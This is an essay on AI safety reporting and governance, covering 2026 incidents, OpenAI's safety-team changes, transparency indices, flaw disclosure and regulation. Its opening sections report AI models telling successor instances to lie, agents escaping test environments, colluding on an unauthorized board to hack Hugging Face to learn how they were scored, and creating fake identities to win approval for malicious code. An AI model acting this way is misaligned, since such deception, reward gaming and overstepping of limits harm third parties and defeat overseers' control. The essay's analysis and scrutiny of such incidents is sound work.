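In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months and promised to publish further ones quickly (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Pearl (2026), in *Be Transparent Only If Asked*, reports that models had invented a citation, tried to use an exposed access key, and told later instances of themselves to lie. The last can happen because a model working on a long task writes a summary for a fresh instance to continue from. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model put improper instructions to its successor in that summary, though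 this was probably rare given the enormous number of training tasks. These cases show that deception is a real problem. OpenAI does not expect always to have a fix, since it said it would report such behaviour whether or not it had "fully explained or mitigated" it.

Other incidents that summer did harm outside the laboratory. Ruwitch's *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning* (2026) described AI agents (models that can use software and act on their own) that left their test environments and hacked other systems. It also reported that some experts consider the technology fundamentally unpredictable. According to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, one model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. That case involved both the persuasion Knight had warned about and the misbehaviour he wanted people to study.

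In the best-documented case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR published its findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

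Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own Claude models, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

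Knight's reading of the Bing conversation still explains part of this. Someone had told Claude that it was in a simulation, much as Roose had given Bing a role, and it acted accordingly. But Bing could only produce words, whereas a model that can run programs can break into a real company if it keeps playing a role it should have dropped. By 2026, models had also misbehaved without anyone trying to provoke them. The testers had asked for hacking within limits, and the models went beyond those limits.

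Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* argues that reporters should not exaggerate the humanity of machines when they describe such events. Knight said of chatbots in March 2023 that "they go rogue", but he has generally agreed with the review, and in November 2025 he published a post disputing that language models seem conscious. The advice is sensible, since "rogue" makes it easy to forget the company that set up the test, but it has little bearing on the danger. Hinton's argument about subgoals does not require consciousness. An agent that breaks into a computer to find out how its test is scored has pursued a subgoal whether or not it feels anything, and Confino notes that Hinton is careful to say AI is not self-aware as humans are.

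The Hugging Face break-in is therefore some evidence for Hinton's mechanism. It is weak evidence for extinction, because pursuing a better score is very different from pursuing control of the world, and people found out what the agents had done. But it also supports a doubt Knight raised in 2023. He had heard people ask whether anyone should want language models to set their own goals, and he thought the question was fair, given how much trouble very intelligent humans cause. He insisted that this was "not an existential risk", only a matter of deciding which human traits to leave out. Hinton had said in May that his "big worry" was that someone would give machines the ability to create subgoals. Both men were worried about letting machines set their own goals, which the companies went on to do.

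The incidents have also weakened the contrast between remote dangers and those that companies can be sued over. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI*.

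## Safety promises, company secrecy and regulation

Lawsuits come after the damage, and until then the public has mostly had to rely on companies' safety promises. In May 2024 Knight reported that OpenAI had ended one of the best-known of these by disbanding its superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists the *Wired* article under his name, dated 17 May, as "OpenAI's Long-Term AI Risk Team Has Disbanded".

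### The superalignment team

OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped invent the method of training models on human preferences. That method depends on raters recognising good answers, and the team was working on the problem that people might not be able to judge the work of an AI much smarter than they are. OpenAI warned in its announcement, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for a human, so the researchers could study the problem before any superhuman AI existed.

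OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

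The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year and the team received a quarter of its allotment each year, OpenAI could keep its promise while the team's share of the total fell from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in the week of Knight's report. As a member of OpenAI's board, Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. He then publicly expressed regret, and had not returned to work since the vote. He left on polite terms and, as Fortune (2024) reported, said he trusted OpenAI to make AGI "both safe and beneficial". Leike criticized the company as he left, saying that he had long disagreed with its leadership about its core priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety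 culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

*Wired* confirmed that the team had been dissolved, that other research groups would absorb its work, and that John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credits "Wired and other outlets" with the first confirmation, and Bloomberg reported the dissolution the same day. Kahn's story about computing power came four days later and was more damaging, because denying a team computing power is harder to justify than reorganising it.

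OpenAI said it was integrating the superalignment team's work more deeply into its research, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman agreed with Leike that there was much more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described an approach built on rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". This is a reasonable way to make current models safer, but it doesn't replace the team's work, which concerned future systems whose behaviour people might be unable to judge by testing.

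Peter Salib, a law professor, drew the harshest conclusion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), inferring that Sutskever and Leike left because OpenAI had given up on safety. He reasoned that someone who fears AI has strong reasons to stay at the leading lab, with access to the best models and the chance to raise the alarm. If safety work had become unnecessary, the two could have moved to equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable. The argument fits Leike fairly well, since he complained about resources and went to a competitor, but it fits Sutskever badly, because the failed attempt to remove Altman is enough to explain why he left.

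Few former employees had said anything like this before, possibly because OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and would fix it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity.

### Later reorganisations

By August 2024, nearly half the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left over several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). In October, OpenAI broke up its AGI readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage, who wanted more freedom to publish, wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

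OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team early in 2026. The team's seven members moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite the team's name, its closure is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety research. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI had described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and called the change a routine reorganisation.

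The Preparedness team mattered more because it assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The disagreement is largely about whether to call the current arrangement a team. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI said they all report to its head of safety.

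There is a case for spreading safety specialists across product teams. Specialists who work alongside the engineers see problems early, while a central team can write warnings that nobody acts on. Google and Meta had already spread out their own safety staff and given similar reasons. People inside a product team may find it harder to stop the product, but a separate team is no guarantee either. Superalignment had its own name and two famous leaders and still couldn't get enough chips. The power to delay a model matters more than how safety staff are organized, and in early August OpenAI did slow its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold.

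In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three shared, which OpenAI treats as confidential.

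### Knight's case for openness

Knight had objected to this kind of secrecy in 2023, when he told the Carnegie Council that many brilliant people could help explain the behaviour that worried everyone if companies let them examine the models. He was particularly suspicious of companies that asked for regulation. By his account, they wanted a national register and a ban on building powerful AI without permission, but only they would be on the register, and they would still "not reveal how this stuff works".

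A licensing rule can entrench the leading firms even if they propose it sincerely. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford that, but a university group or start-up might have to give up. The leading firms would then face fewer competitors, and if they also kept their models secret, fewer outsiders would know enough to question them.

Knight's remedy was more openness. In March 2023 he told the News Literacy Project that models should "potentially" be more open source, so that start-ups, researchers and individuals, as well as big companies, could benefit from them. He also thought researchers with access could study what disinformation campaigns would look like and prepare countermeasures. He accepted that the technology could do harm, but was more worried that it would be "locked within a few big companies". In November 2025 he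 credited Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, with starting the open-source AI movement. This gives LeCun too much credit, since EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had released open language models before Meta did.

The labs reply that nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. A company that sells access can ban a user or add a filter when it discovers misuse, but it has no such control over a downloaded copy. Anyone with modest skill can retrain that copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI made this point even when it released its own open-weight models in August 2025.

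This is a strong argument against releasing a model that could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, but a weaker argument that secrecy keeps such abilities out of circulation. Mozilla, a browser maker that campaigns for open software, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models were about four months behind closed ones in the length of task they could complete. If that is roughly right, a lab that withholds its parameters mostly delays the spread of such abilities. A delay of a few months can still be valuable, because software companies can use it to repair the flaws that a strong model finds. Mozilla also reported that Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

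Open weights would also have given Knight only part of what he wanted, because they don't show what data a model learned from or what its developer found in safety tests. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures that wider kind of openness. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what it says about the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

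The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies out of 100, was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14. Meta fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Over the same period, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google lost six and Anthropic lost five.

The fall in the average overstates the change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder and scored four companies for the first time. Without those four, which scored low, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly eight of the 17 points lost. The 2024 rise was also partly due to method, because companies could submit information they had not published before. But changed criteria do not explain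 why the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The details support Knight's complaint. Six companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Companies published many safety evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them.

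The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could publish everything about a dangerous model and score well. Wan and colleagues found that the big frontier labs clustered in the middle, and suspect these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, publishing scores will not lead them to disclose much more.

### Reporting flaws

In March 2025 Knight covered a proposal to let outsiders find problems without waiting for companies to disclose them. Shayne Longpre of MIT and many colleagues proposed this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted to adopt a practice from computer security, where independent researchers routinely look for vulnerabilities, report them privately, and publish once the company has had time to release a fix.

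The AI industry had no system that worked well for reporting flaws. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to print personal information from its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. Someone who finds a flaw like that may not know whom to tell or what to include. Searching for flaws may also break the company's terms of use, so the researcher may lose their account or face legal threats. And since a trick that works on one model often works on others, a private report to one developer leaves the other models exposed.

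The group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, so that companies could reproduce them and judge how serious they are. They wanted developers to run disclosure programs, some with cash rewards, that cover more than conventional security bugs, and to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. They also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. Longpre told Myers, who covered the plan for Stanford, that software companies had once been just as unwilling to hear about security bugs.

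*FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a later system for reporting AI flaws, cites evidence from computer security that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up companies' fixes. HackerOne, which runs reward programs for finding bugs, backed the proposal, though it stands to gain business from it. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne has since been building a framework for the legal protection. The US Department of Justice had said four years earlier that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, and HackerOne wants companies to give AI researchers similar assurances.

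AI flaws are harder to report and fix than software bugs. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but no single line makes a language model leak data or give dangerous advice. Its developer has to retrain it or add a filter, which may only make the failure rarer. A report therefore needs to include how often the flaw appears, and publishing it may help attackers for longer than publishing a software bug would. Outsiders also can't test models they can't use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so a public reporting system would probably not have caught the problem in advance. Catching it would have required inspectors inside the company whose access the company could not revoke.

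### The forecast about regulation

Only a law could give inspectors that right. In March 2023 Knight saw "a lot of momentum" for regulating AI and thought companies might have to disclose when they were using it. But in October he told the Carnegie Council he did not think "we are going to see hugely meaningful regulations". He said experts were telling governments that AI would change everything, so "the last thing they want to do is pump the brakes on it". He compared AI to self-driving cars, which American officials had been reluctant to regulate because they wanted the industry to take off. He added that very rich companies were lobbying to pre-empt regulation, and he dismissed the voluntary rules that the White House was then collecting from them.

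He was right to distrust voluntary rules. OpenAI's promise to the superalignment team was public and specific enough to make headlines, but nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI was keeping it, let alone force it to.

Knight underestimated the European Union, whose plans he had called only "slightly more stringent". The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The rules are strict on paper, but their effect depends on whether the Commission is willing to enforce them against companies that Europe also wants to attract.

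California is a harder case for his reasoning, because it is home to OpenAI and Anthropic and has a lot to gain from AI. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, a strict safety bill that OpenAI had opposed, much as Knight would have predicted. But a year later the state enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law mostly requires disclosure and lets companies decide whether to release a model. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab. Still, a company that ignored its published plan would now be breaking the law, so SB 53 makes one kind of safety promise enforceable.

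Federal policy has been closer to what Knight expected. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues cited the European and Californian laws as examples of enacted AI regulation, but nothing from Congress. The later decision not to ban open models also fits his view that the US government would not want to hold the technology back.

In his explanation, Knight assumed that politicians would see AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power, but the agent break-ins of 2026 gave them a reason to see it as a source of damage too. TNW reported that House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand answers, but such letters don't oblige companies to admit inspectors. If Congress ever requires companies to get permission to build powerful models, it will have to deal with Knight's other worry, that such a rule would protect the leading firms.
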